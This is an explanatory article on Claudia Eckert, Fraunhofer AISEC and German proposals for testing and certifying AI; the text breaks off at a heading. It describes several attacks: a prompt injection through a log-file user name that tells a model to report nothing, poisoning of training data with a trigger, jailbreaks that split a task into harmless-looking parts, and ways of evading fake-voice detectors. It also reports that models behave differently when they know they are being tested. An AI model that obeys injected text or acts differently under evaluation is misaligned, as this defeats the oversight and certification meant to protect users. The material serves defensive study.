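# Claudia Eckert on testing and certifying trustworthy AI systems

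## Who Claudia Eckert is, and what testing and certification mean

Claudia Eckert (born 1959) is a German computer scientist who works on IT security. She is a professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and co-president of acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences. She also founded the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security (AISEC), a research institute near Munich that develops ways of protecting chips, software and cloud services against attack. (She is not the Claudia M. Eckert who is a professor of design at the Open University in Britain.)

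Eckert is the lead author of one of the German proposals for testing and certifying artificial intelligence, a paper published in June 2025 by the scientific working group of Germany's National Cyber Security Council (Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe Nationaler Cyber-Sicherheitsrat, 2025). The group wants "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is robust, preserves privacy, is transparent and traceable, and does not discriminate. To achieve this, it calls for new methods of testing models and for certification schemes that make the models' quality comparable.

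### Career and offices

Eckert comes from Duisburg, studied computer science in Bonn and took her doctorate at TUM in 1993 with a thesis on the construction of secure distributed systems. After a professorship in Bremen, she held the chair for IT security in Darmstadt from 2001, where she also ran another Fraunhofer institute, the Institute for Secure Information Technology. She moved to Munich in 2008. Some of her research deals with how adversaries try to fool AI systems. In 2015 she and five co-authors published a conference paper on training data poisoning, which means slipping manipulated examples into the data a program learns from. In 2018 she and six co-authors published a paper on altering malicious programs so that a detector built on deep learning lets them through.

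Eckert set up Fraunhofer AISEC in 2009 as a project group, and it became an independent institute in December 2013. It has about 260 employees. She was its managing director until the end of September 2026, according to *Claudia Eckert*, a speaker profile from the Berlin science organisation Falling Walls. On 1 October, Franziska Boenisch became a director and Georg Sigl, a director since 2010, became managing director, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Press Releases*. Eckert remains a professor at TUM.

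The chair and the institute benefited from each other's work. In Akademie Aktuell's *Das ganze Innovations-Ökosystem braucht einen Ruck* (2026), an interview in the magazine of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities, she described the university side as more fundamental and said that the institute's work flows back into teaching. AISEC also works for paying customers, since contract research is the core of Fraunhofer's business. So when Eckert, as its director, called for more testing, she knew the field and her institute stood to gain from it.

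As president of acatech, Eckert advises politicians and the public on all of engineering. The academy's executive board elected her unanimously, according to TUM's *Claudia Eckert becomes President of the National Academy of Science and Engineering* (2025), and she took office on 1 July 2025. Two people share the post, one for science and one for industry. Her first counterpart was Thomas Weber. Siegfried Russwurm, a former member of the Siemens management board, succeeded Weber on 1 April 2026 (acatech, 2026).

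The presidency gave her two further routes to the federal government. She and the research minister, Dorothee Bär, chair the steering committee of Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network of around 200 AI experts from business, science and society. And acatech coordinates the Strategy Group for Technology and Innovation, in which scientists, company representatives and politicians advise the government. Chancellor Friedrich Merz invites the group to its meetings. It has discussed AI and defence since November 2025, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Strategy Group for Technology and Innovation Consults on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

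### Her public statements

Eckert speaks in public mostly about cybersecurity and innovation policy, and AI comes up inside those subjects. An early example is Eckert (2025), *Entwicklungen im Bereich Cybersicherheit*, the slides from her talk on 29 January 2025, which the Munich chamber of commerce has put online. One slide briefly covers "insecure AI", with manipulated training data, the interception of inputs and outputs, and data protection as examples. On another, she puts forward the thesis that regulation provides good guard rails. She argues that rules cause work but also establish a minimum of protection, and that companies need to comply with some of them to sell in the EU at all. Her list of measures ends with "conformance attestation", which she divides into documentation, testing and attestation. All of this concerned cybersecurity law, and the talk's table of ten laws from around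 the world did not include the EU's AI Act.

The June 2025 paper goes much further on AI. It carries the working group's name, so its recommendations are the group's, but AISEC has been somewhat inconsistent about who wrote it. In the opening letter of Fraunhofer AISEC's 2025 newsletter, *Innovating with Security*, Eckert and Sigl call the institute the lead author. A later item in the newsletter credits the paper to Eckert, and on *GenAI*, its page on generative AI and cybersecurity, AISEC names her personally as lead author. It seems fair to assume that she agrees with the paper, but it is less safe to attribute any particular sentence to her.

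Her statements since then are broader. *Innovation policy* (Eckert, 2026), an opinion piece in the magazine VDE dialog of 1 January 2026, is about the Hightech Agenda, the federal government's technology programme. In it, she counts AI among the research fields on which new technologies are based. As co-chair of Plattform Lernende Systeme, she also signed the foreword to the *Fortschrittsbericht*, the network's progress report for 2024 and 2025.

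The February 2026 interview with Akademie Aktuell was mainly about innovation and defence, but two of Eckert's remarks also bear on testing. The first is that absolute security does not exist, because any system that people can use can also be attacked. She said this of cybersecurity in general, and concluded that operators should prepare to contain attacks and recover from them. If she is right, and few in her field would disagree, no one can honestly certify that a system is secure. A certificate can at most record which attacks testers tried and what happened.

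She also wants politicians to clear away regulatory hurdles, though she does not say which ones, and she calls the German innovation system too rigid. This is slightly at odds with the guard rails of the year before. The two are compatible if the hurdles are slow funding programmes and divided responsibilities, which she criticises at greatest length, and the guard rails are security requirements for products. In the same interview she even suggests stricter approval procedures for systems that nobody can physically reach once they are in use.

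### Why nobody can check a learned program line by line

Much of the case for new test methods rests on how AI systems are developed. One example is a program that reads chest X-rays and marks those that may show a tumour. *Safe AI in medicine*, Plattform Lernende Systeme's interview with Abtin Rad of the testing company TÜV SÜD, names software for evaluating X-ray images as one use of AI and discusses how such systems can help patients or, when faulty, harm them.

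The specification for an ordinary medical program, such as one that controls an infusion pump, might require that the pump never deliver more than a set amount per hour. An inspector can find the lines of code that enforce the limit and work out whether they always do. Small, critical programs can even be formally verified, which means proving mathematically that a system has a precisely stated property for all inputs in a given range. Such proofs exist for seL4, an operating-system core, and AISEC joined the foundation behind it in September 2026.

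This approach fails in two ways with the X-ray reader. The lines of code that exist are the wrong ones to inspect, because they belong to the training program. That program took many thousands of X-rays that doctors had already labelled and adjusted a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the output mostly matched the labels. The hospital essentially buys that set of numbers. No single number stands for "tumour", and each one affects many verdicts. The Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe Nationaler Cyber-Sicherheitsrat puts the number of parameters at about 175 billion for GPT-3, a language model that was already out of date when the group wrote. An X-ray reader can work with a few million, which is still far more than anyone can read and understand.

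The specification is missing too. Nobody can write down, in terms of pixel brightness, what every tumour looks like. If somebody could, the program would hardly need to learn it from examples.

So testers have to run the system and check its results. Suppose they give it 300 X-rays that show a tumour, none of them used in training, and it marks all 300. A system that misses a share *p* of tumours would pass this test with probability (1 − *p*)^300, which for *p* = 1 per cent is about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system misses at most about one tumour in a hundred. This holds only for images that resemble the test images, from similar patients and machines, and it assumes that nobody is choosing images to make the system fail.

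### Safety and security

That last assumption distinguishes safety from security. Safety means protecting people from malfunctions, such as a program that starts to overlook tumours after a hospital buys a new X-ray machine with a different contrast. Security means protecting against attackers, such as somebody who copies the patients' images from the server without affecting the diagnoses.

An attack on the program's readings is both a security breach and a danger to patients, because it can cause a cancer to be missed. An intruder in the hospital's network could change an image so slightly that no doctor would notice, but enough that the program passes it as healthy. Or somebody could have tampered with the training data months earlier, adding images of tumours with a small mark in the corner and the label "healthy", until the program learned to pass any image with that mark.

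The test with 300 images offers little protection against an attacker, because it samples ordinary cases and probably none of them carries the attacker's mark. An attacker needs only one alteration that works, and can search for it. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly when its inputs are unusual, faulty or deliberately manipulated. Testers have to check for deliberate manipulation separately.

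The German word *Sicherheit* means both safety and security, which makes the two easy to confuse. When Eckert says that there is no absolute *Sicherheit*, she is talking about security against attackers. DGUV Forum (2021), the magazine of Germany's statutory accident insurers, printed an almost identical sentence, that AI offers no hundred-per-cent *Sicherheit* for now, but it was about people getting hurt at work.

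### Four ways of examining the X-ray reader

A **security test** examines a system for weaknesses that an attacker could use. For the X-ray reader, security specialists would do this in the maker's own laboratory or an outside one. They would try to break into the server, and they would test the program with images built to mislead it. The second part is adversarial testing, which uses inputs or data designed to make an AI system fail. The test produces a list of weaknesses, and a short list may mean that the system is sound or that the testers ran out of time. AISEC does this kind of work on hardware, and in June 2026 it became a security testing partner of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip.

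An **audit** checks a system, its documents and its maker's processes against stated criteria. The auditor of the X-ray reader might never run the program, but she would ask where the training images came from, who labelled them, whether they include enough women and older patients, and what the company does when a hospital reports an error. A firm can do well in the audit and badly in the security test, or the other way round. For example, its records may be in perfect order even though changing a few pixels makes the program mistake a tumour for healthy lung.

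**Certification** is a formal statement, usually by an independent body, that a system meets stated criteria. The certifier draws on test results and audit reports, its own or other people's, and issues a conclusion under its own name. The certificate's value therefore depends on the criteria. If they include no adversarial tests, the X-ray reader can hold a valid certificate and still be easy for a competent attacker to defeat.

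A certificate gives the hospital some insight into a product it cannot examine itself. *Certification of AI-based Systems*, a project page from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, notes that a system that diagnoses a disease correctly is of no help if neither doctor nor patient trusts it. Jörn Müller-Quade, a cryptographer at the same institute, says in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Trustworthy AI Systems* that certificates can provide orientation, but that not every AI system needs testing.

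A **conformity assessment** is the legal procedure that shows a product meets the requirements of an EU law. Legislation sets the criteria, and the manufacturer must take part and is responsible for the result. For some products, usually including software that helps diagnose disease, the law also requires a notified body, an independent organisation that a state designates to carry out these assessments. Its staff examine the technical file, how risks are handled, and the evidence that the software does what the manufacturer claims. If the product meets the requirements, the manufacturer may put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU. A security test or an audit can supply part of the evidence, but neither can replace the procedure.

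An infusion pump changes little after it leaves the factory, but the maker of software that reads X-rays may retrain it every few months on new images. Each retraining changes the numbers that determine the software's results, so a certificate issued for the March version is weak evidence about the June version. Some systems keep learning while they are in use. A testing expert told DGUV Forum in 2021 that his field could not test or certify such systems, because nobody can know how the model will behave after the day of the test. One response is to forbid such learning in products that need a certificate. Another is continuous certification, which renews the evidence, largely automatically, as the system changes. This requires tests that a machine can run repeatedly without an expert present, and many of those tests have yet to be developed for machine-learning systems.

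## Why Eckert wants generative AI tested, and the tests she proposes

In the June 2025 paper, the group asks politicians to support work on those missing tests. The paper covers what generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or program code, can do for attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. The group is rather hopeful about defence. It thinks generative AI could read log files, find weak points in software and eventually make attacks so expensive that many criminals go out of business. But it considers this possible only if the AI is trustworthy, so it also addresses testing and certification.

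### The argument

The Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe Nationaler Cyber-Sicherheitsrat spreads its argument over several chapters. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Generative AI is already part of consumer products, office IT and, increasingly, industrial control systems, and many automated actions depend on its output.
2. Attackers can manipulate it, and it can produce false output even when nobody attacks it.
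3. If people rely on AI with these faults, the benefits they hoped for turn into additional risks.
4. Generative AI therefore has to be trustworthy, and somebody has to show this with evidence that allows comparison between models.

Few people would dispute that generative AI is widely used, though the group offers no figures. Language models produce false output because they calculate from their training data which words are likely to come next, even where the data give no reliable basis for an answer. The resulting text can be fluent but wrong, which people in the field call hallucination. Developers can connect a model to a database of checked documents that it searches while answering. According to the group, this reduces hallucination considerably but does not eliminate it.

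Attackers can manipulate a model through its input, which is called prompt injection. Suppose a company uses a language model to read its servers' log files, which record who logged in and what each program did. An intruder who knows this could choose a user name that reads like an instruction to report nothing unusual. The model would then process that name with the rest of the log. Attackers can also poison the training data, or hide something in a ready-made model or plug-in that the company gets from a third party.

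A log reader that misses break-ins is arguably worse than none, because a company without one would at least know that nobody had read the logs. The group itself gives similar examples. A manipulated assistant could recommend faulty security settings, or an assistant could hallucinate them, and an attacker could obtain the results of regular security scans, which list the company's weak points.

The step from "AI has to be trustworthy" to "we need tests and certificates" has the least support. A reader could accept everything before it and still prefer strict liability for manufacturers, or prefer to keep generative AI away from critical tasks. The missing reason is that buyers, like the hospital with the X-ray reader, cannot judge such a system for themselves. Müller-Quade, who is also a member of the group, makes this point in his interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme and adds that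 a certificate gives conscientious manufacturers a market advantage.

The paper is also inconsistent about manipulation. In the chapter on risks, the working group calls the potential damage from manipulated generative AI foreseeable and very critical, but then sets these risks aside because researchers have worked on them for some time. Yet it lists prompt injection and data poisoning on the same page, and in its third recommendation it asks for tests that uncover manipulation. The most likely explanation is that a problem can be researched for a long time and still be unsolved. Eckert's own paper on poisoning dates from 2015, and she was still asking for tests ten years later. But the group doesn't say how often such attacks succeed, so anyone who wants to know how urgent the tests are has to look elsewhere, for instance at the attacks that AISEC's researchers have tried.

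### What a certificate can promise

Eckert told Akademie Aktuell that absolute security does not exist. She was not talking about AI certificates, but the same limit applies to them. A certificate for the log reader could state, for example, that testers spent twenty days attacking version 4.2 with a listed set of techniques, that three attacks worked, and that the maker has since fixed the faults. If somebody had also proved a property mathematically, the certificate could state that the property always holds within a narrow range of inputs.

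Testing could also cover what happens after an attack succeeds. In the interview, Eckert asks how operators can prevent domino effects, seal off the affected areas without paralysing everything else, and shut systems down and restart them in a controlled way. Testers can check such things, for example by switching off the log reader without warning to see whether the staff still notice a break-in. Recommendation 3 of the June 2025 paper does not mention tests of this kind. That seems to be a gap, since Eckert expects some attacks to get through.

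### Recommendation 3

The recommendation is only two paragraphs long, and most of it lists things for others to develop. The working group first wants new test methods and new criteria catalogues, which are lists of requirements for a certifier to work through. These should cover both generative AI itself and "AI ecosystems", meaning everything needed to train and run a model, including the training data, the interfaces, the cloud platform and the users' devices. For the log reader, a certifier would examine the language model and also check who can write to the log files. This broad scope makes the certifier's job much bigger, but it makes sense because the trick with the user name works without any change to the model.

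The group wants automated tests and continuous certification because the products change so fast. It does not describe a procedure, but the tests would presumably resemble the automatic testing that software companies already do. Whenever the maker changed the model, its data or its standing instructions, a program would run the log reader on several thousand logs with known break-ins, some containing planted instructions, and count the break-ins it missed. The certificate would lapse if the log reader missed more than a set number. People would still have to choose that number and add new attacks as criminals invent them.

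Elsewhere in the paper, the group suggests using generative AI to check automatically whether companies comply with security and data protection law, and to document the results. If certifiers of AI did the same, they would be relying on the kind of system they had to check. The group warns more generally that an AI assistant for security work can itself become a considerable risk.

The next method is penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The group wants to extend it to AI as adversarial testing. When a penetration tester finds an unpatched server, the owner can close the hole by installing the patch. But when a tester finds a wording that makes the log reader produce a false report, the maker may block that wording without stopping the next, because the number of possible wordings is practically endless. A system that passes adversarial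 tests may therefore still have faults.

This is presumably why the group also wants formal verification, for which it names four tools. Coq and Isabelle/HOL are proof assistants, in which a person writes a mathematical proof and the program checks every step. TLA+ is a language for describing how a system moves from one state to the next, so that a program can search all the states for a forbidden one. Marabou is made specifically for neural networks. The group lists all four as ways of verifying certain properties of neural networks, but the first three are better suited to the software around the model. TLA+, for example, could help show that no new version of the log reader goes into service before it has passed its tests.

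The group aims to formally certify safety-critical base components and so provide a "chain of trust", a familiar idea in computer security. When a phone starts, a chip checks the first program, which checks the next, and so on until the operating system is running. For AI, the links would be verified base components and verified processes for adapting them. But the phone's chip checks only that nobody has altered the program. A buyer of AI wants assurance about how the system behaves, and adapting a model changes its behavior.

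The recommendation does not specify who should do the testing, what it would cost or what result a system needs to pass. At the end of the paper, the group adds that the BSI, Germany's federal office for IT security, will have an important role, and that the governing parties promised in their coalition agreement to test AI for trustworthiness.

### A proof for a very small network

The following example is invented and does not come from the group's paper. It shows the kind of work a tool like Marabou does.

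A neural network consists largely of weighted sums, each followed by a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. So ReLU(3) is 3, and ReLU(−3) is 0. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

Suppose the network raises an alarm whenever f is positive. For the input (0.5, 0.5), f = ReLU(1) − ReLU(0) = 1, so the alarm sounds. Now suppose an attacker can shift each of the two input values up or down by a limited amount. The task is to prove that f stays positive for every shift within that limit.

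If the limit is 0.1, both values lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Then x1 + x2 is at least 0.8 and x1 − x2 is at most 0.2, so f is at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the alarm always sounds. This method, called interval bounds, takes a few additions and covers infinitely many inputs, which no finite number of tests could do.

With a limit of 0.3, both values lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The sum is at least 0.4 and the difference at most 0.6, so the same method gives only f ≥ −0.2. This does not mean that the attacker can silence the alarm. The bound combines the smallest sum, which requires x1 = 0.2, with the largest difference, which requires x1 = 0.8, so no input can reach it.

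Splitting the problem into two cases gets rid of this error:

- If x1 is at least as large as x2, then f = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is at least 0.4.
- If x1 is smaller than x2, the second ReLU is 0 and f = x1 + x2, which is also at least 0.4.

So f ≥ 0.4, and the alarm is safe after all. With a limit of 0.5, the attacker can choose the input (1, 0), which gives f = 1 − 1 = 0 and keeps the alarm silent. The property is then false, so no method can prove it. For a limit of ε up to 0.5, interval bounds give f ≥ 1 − 4ε and the two cases give f ≥ 1 − 2ε. The alarm is therefore safe for limits from 0.25 up to just below 0.5, but interval bounds cannot prove it.

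Only one ReLU needed splitting here, because x1 + x2 is never negative within these limits. Every further ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative may double the number of cases. Twenty of them can produce about a million cases, and 300 can produce more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe. Good tools rule out many cases early, but this is not guaranteed. The Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe Nationaler Cyber-Sicherheitsrat acknowledges that scaling and automating these methods is a main challenge, and it does not name a language model for which anyone has done this.

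### Objections to the proposal

The alarm was easy to verify partly because "f stays positive" is a precise statement, while "trustworthy" is not a precise term. Even robustness, the most mathematical item in the group's definition, is hard to define for text. Shifting a number by 0.1 is clearly a small change, but adding the single word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning. Non-discrimination is even harder to define because there are several ways to measure it, and they can conflict.

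Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that quality criteria depend heavily on the application. A system that sorts job applications needs different criteria from one that inspects car bodies. The guideline, first published in German in 2021, is a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer IAIS, a sister institute of AISEC. It divides trustworthiness into fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The June 2025 definition has no item for autonomy and control, so "trustworthy" could mean different things on two certificates.

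The paper supports a partial reply. The group says only that formal methods can verify certain properties, and relies on catalogues and tests for the rest. It also prefers models that companies or authorities train for one field, and it is easier to specify what a model that reads logs must do than what a general chatbot must do. But someone would still have to choose a measure of discrimination, and the group gives no guidance on which to use.

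Retraining can make a proof out of date, as it does a certificate for the X-ray reader. Suppose the maker retrains the alarm network, and the second ReLU now counts double, so that f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 − x2). For the input (0.5, 0.5) the result is still 1, so a quick check of that input would show no difference. But with a limit of 0.3 the attacker can now choose (0.8, 0.2), for which f = 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the alarm does not go off. The old proof is still correct for the earlier network, but that network is no longer in use.

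The group answers this objection best. It notes that large models are often out of date within months and proposes continuous certification. Müller-Quade agrees in his Plattform Lernende Systeme interview that a single static certification is not enough for systems that learn. But the chain of trust would hold only if somebody repeated the proof after each retraining, or proved that the retraining could not affect the proven property.

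Repeating an assessment takes a lot of time if even a single round is slow, and there is some evidence that it is. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tried to certify a real system with the IAIS catalogue. They chose RIOT, an art installation in which the plot of a film depends on the viewer's facial expression, which a neural network classifies from webcam pictures as anger, fear, calm or surprise. They rated the risk in each of the catalogue's six dimensions, then worked through the questions on two of them, reliability and fairness. They judged the system's reliability certifiable if its testing and documentation improved. They judged that its fairness could not be certified as it stood, because nobody had defined which groups of people the system should treat equally or how to measure this.

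They found the catalogue thorough but slow to use. Some questions were nearly the same, and there was no guidance on how to answer the questions. The catalogue also has the auditor review only documents, not code. A fault in RIOT was unlikely to injure anyone, so they rated safety and security as a low risk and did not assess it further. The trial therefore provides no evidence about resistance to attacks.

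Some of these difficulties came from the choice of system. RIOT's developers had moved on years before, nobody could fill the gaps in the records, and the auditors had to assume which version of the network the installation used. A company that wanted a certificate would have staff to answer questions. But the network was an easy case in other respects, because it had only 15,640 parameters and its code was public. Autischer, Kowald and Waxnegger state in their poster on the same trial, *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, that no complete and practical procedure for certifying AI exists yet.

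The June 2025 paper recommends automated tests and schemes that certifiers can apply efficiently, which is a reasonable response to the slowness. Adversarial testing would also make up for the catalogue's reliance on documents. But automation would not have helped with RIOT's fairness, because a program cannot measure equal treatment until people have defined it.

Müller-Quade draws a different conclusion from the effort involved. He told Plattform Lernende Systeme that only more critical AI systems, such as those in self-driving cars or medical technology, should need certification. If a program suggests the wrong piece of music, he says, "that is certainly no drama". His view is broadly consistent with the June 2025 paper, which restricts formal certification to safety-critical components but sets no threshold for the other tests. A threshold is harder to set for generative AI because the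 same language model can suggest music in one product and firewall settings in another. It would be sensible to judge criticality by use and to test the shared model as strictly as its most critical use requires.

The newest objection is that a system may behave differently in a test than in use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic, before its release. In 96 per cent of the runs in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

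A model may consider that it is being tested and still behave the same way. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Giving the right purpose and giving a wrong one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. So a test can also make a system look less safe than it is, but knowing this doesn't help a certifier who can't tell which way the error goes.

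It is unclear which way awareness of being tested shifts Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that this awareness contributed to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of the company's automated audits. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

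The June 2025 paper does not address this. A formal proof would avoid the problem, because it covers every input in its range whether or not the input looks like a test, but such proofs are hardest to obtain for large models. Certifiers could also gather evidence by monitoring the system in everyday use after they approve it. This may also become less reliable, because several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

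## How Fraunhofer AISEC tests AI, including for vehicles and medicine

The working group gave no figures on how often attacks on AI succeed, but AISEC's researchers have measured this for one kind of system, programs that detect faked voices. Much of this work comes from the Cognitive Security Technologies department, which uses AI to find weaknesses in other systems and also looks for weaknesses in AI itself.

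The department is developing a procedure that tests how vulnerable an AI model is and expresses the result in key figures, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Cognitive Security Technologies*. The institute compares this to a penetration test. Its staff can then "harden" the model by changing it so that attacks work less often. For customers, they also check face-recognition cameras, voice recognition and training data. A data check looks for honest mistakes as well as poisoning, so it might catch the tumour images labelled "healthy" before the X-ray reader was trained on them. *Cognitive Security Technologies* does not explain which key figures AISEC uses or what value would be good enough.

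The idea that AI needs its own tests is older than the June 2025 paper. Adilova, Böttinger and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Security of AI-Systems* that testers cannot apply software testing methods directly to AI, and that ordinary IT security cannot fully protect it. The group came from AISEC, Fraunhofer IAIS, the BSI and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik.

Two of AISEC's projects are less closely connected with testing. SuKI ("security for and with artificial intelligence") is applied research that includes ways of verifying AI security, but AISEC's short description contains no results. AISEC leads AIgenCY, a larger project on generative AI and cybersecurity, with the research centres CISPA and BIFOLD, the Free University of Berlin and the AI company Aleph Alpha. Eckert put the federal funding at five million euros over three years, according to BIFOLD's *Project Launch AIgenCY*.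 Most of the project's topics concern what attackers can do with AI, such as writing malware or running fraud campaigns. The topic closest to testing is how generative models reach their decisions and where they have systematic weaknesses.

### Fooling the detectors of fake voices

Anyone can now copy a person's voice from a few seconds of speech, and the Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe Nationaler Cyber-Sicherheitsrat lists deepfakes among the risks of generative AI. A bank might therefore check its calls with a detector, but the detector is also a learned program and can fail like any other.

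Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *DeePen*, asked how easily such detectors fail. They took genuine and fake recordings from two public collections and altered them in 17 ways, for example by adding music, changing the speed or removing the low frequencies. Then they gave them to six open-source detectors and several commercial ones. They needed no access to the inside of a detector, which would also suit an outside certifier. These are the percentages of recordings that three commercial systems classified correctly, using the collection with the newer fakes:

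| Recording | System I | System II | System III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, unaltered | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Genuine, speed changed | 45 | 6 | 2 |
| Fake, unaltered | 94 | 99 | 100 |
| Fake, speed changed | 69 | 100 | 100 |
| Fake, music added | 59 | 83 | 54 |
| Fake, low frequencies removed | 13 | 81 | 48 |

Changing the speed mostly made genuine recordings look fake. This is of little use to a fraudster, though it could help somebody discredit a real recording or overwhelm the people who check alarms. Flagging a recording with altered speed is also not entirely wrong, since somebody has tampered with it. Removing the low frequencies is more dangerous, because System I then let 87 per cent of the fakes through, and a fraudster can blame the odd sound on a bad telephone line.

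Each percentage comes from at most 200 recordings, so differences of a few points mean little. The researchers also had to keep the vendors' names confidential, so a bank can see from the results that some detectors are much better than others, but not which one to buy. The researchers mention a fourth commercial system that tended to label everything fake even without an attack, but they give no figures for it.

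They then retrained an open-source detector on the altered recordings. Its average accuracy on one collection rose from 82.0 to 94.9 per cent, compared with 99.4 per cent on unaltered recordings, but it still misjudged about one in five recordings with a changed pitch. Training on only nine of the 17 alterations worked almost as well, because some defences carry over. For example, a detector trained on changes of speed also copes better with changes of pitch. This is encouraging, but the eight alterations left out came from the same list, and a criminal may use one that is not on it. Because DeePen is open source, a manufacturer can train its detector on exactly the alterations in the test, so a certifier who used it would probably have to keep some of the attacks secret.

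An even simpler attack is to play the fake through a loudspeaker and record it again. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, did this with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, in six languages and with fakes from four speech generators. They made 132.5 hours of recordings, half of them genuine speech. They scored detectors by equal error rate, which is the share of fakes a detector passes when its threshold is set so that it rejects the same share of genuine recordings.

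The best detector's error rate rose from 4.7 to 18.2 per cent. Nearly all the new errors were fakes that it classified as genuine. Adding artificial noise to the original files had little effect, so the researchers concluded that replaying removes subtle traces of the speech generator that the detector relies on.

As a defence, they retrained the detector on speech processed to sound as if it came from the same rooms and equipment. This lowered the error rate on replayed recordings to 11.0 per cent. A real defender would not know the attacker's room, so this figure is probably optimistic. All the detectors tested were open-source models, and commercial ones may do better or worse. Müller and Kawa also list an affiliation with Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic voices.

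Both experiments support the case for adversarial testing. A certificate based on the original files would have listed an error rate of about 5 per cent, but playing them through a loudspeaker nearly quadrupled that rate. Fake-voice detectors are convenient to test, though, because the tester knows whether each recording is genuine or fake. A language model's output is often harder to mark as right or wrong.

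### Attacks that succeed "up to 100 percent" of the time

Fraunhofer AISEC writes on its generative AI page that current studies document success rates of up to 100 per cent in targeted attacks on leading AI models. The claim concerns jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its maker's safeguards. AISEC does not name the studies, so readers cannot check which models the attackers chose, how many attempts they had or what counted as success.

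"Up to" means this is the highest rate anyone reported, perhaps for one attack on one model. The number of attempts also greatly affects the rate. If a single attempt works 5 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 per cent. A reported success rate of nearly 100 per cent could therefore be accurate even if 95 of every 100 attempts fail.

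Newer models resist some of the older tricks. At a press briefing in May, Jonas Geiping, who leads a research group at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, said users could often get older models to help with a cyberattack by calling it a hacking exercise, but that this no longer works with the better ones (Science Media Center Germany, *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit?*, transcript, 2026). He added that companies find it hard to guarantee complete protection because they tend to block attacks only after seeing them. An attacker can still often split the job into harmless-looking parts and give the model each part separately.

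Geiping gave no success rates. AISEC's figure is a poor guide to how secure any particular current model is, but Geiping's account is consistent with the institute's more modest statement that no system is completely secure.

### Collecting evidence for certificates automatically

AISEC is also working on continuous certification, mainly for cloud services, in the EU research project EMERALD. The paper *EMERALD* (Banse, Fanta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it should work. Its first author, Christian Banse, heads AISEC's Service and Application Security department (Fraunhofer AISEC, *Automated certification of cloud services and applications*).

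One requirement might be that a cloud service encrypts data in transit with an up-to-date protocol, version 1.2 or later. A program can check this setting every five minutes. AISEC's tool Clouditor collects such settings, its tool Codyze examines program code, and language models are meant to extract evidence from the company's written policies. A shared database links this evidence to the requirements of a certification scheme. The certificate stays valid if every check passes. If one fails, the system records a minor or major deviation, which the owner has to fix.

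EMERALD is also meant to cover AI models. One of its four levels of evidence concerns whether a model meets requirements for fairness, robustness or vulnerability, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Automated cloud certification with EMERALD*. By April 2025 the project had a prototype for this called AI-SEC (short for "AI Security Evidence Collector"), according to *Evidence Management for Continuous Certification as a Service in the Cloud* on CORDIS, the EU's research database. CORDIS also lists an interim version of the project's work on certifying machine-learning models among the results. But Fraunhofer AISEC still considers the complete integration of AI requirements one of the open questions.

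Measuring a model's robustness is harder than checking an encryption setting, because it requires a test such as DeePen, while a program can read the setting directly. EMERALD could quickly pass the robustness score to a certifier, but the score would be no more reliable than the test that produced it.

### Driverless trucks

ATLAS-L4 was a three-year project on driverless trucks for motorways. "L4" means level 4 automation, at which a vehicle drives itself under defined conditions without needing a human ready to take over. Fraunhofer AISEC reports in its 2025 newsletter that about 150 engineers from twelve partners took part. The partners included the truck maker MAN, the suppliers Bosch, Knorr-Bremse and Leoni, the company Fernride, the testing company TÜV SÜD, the motorway operator Autobahn GmbH and the technical universities of Munich and Braunschweig.

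In the newsletter's opening letter, Eckert and Sigl say AISEC contributes cybersecurity analyses for the trucks and protection concepts for the transport system. They do not mention testing the AI that recognises lanes and other vehicles. Analysing the vehicle system would typically involve checking whether an intruder could send a false braking command through the truck's internal network or interfere with its radio link. Testing the driving AI would involve checking whether a few stickers could make it misread a road sign, which can happen even if the truck is well protected against intruders.

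AISEC has people who could run the second kind of test. Cognitive Security Technologies gives autonomous driving as an example of a field where attacks on AI matter. Bavaria's economics minister, Hubert Aiwanger, also mentioned autonomous driving when he awarded AISEC five million euros for the Cognitive Security project, according to Invest in Bavaria's *Funding for Fraunhofer Institute*. Neither account includes test results from a vehicle.

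### Medical data

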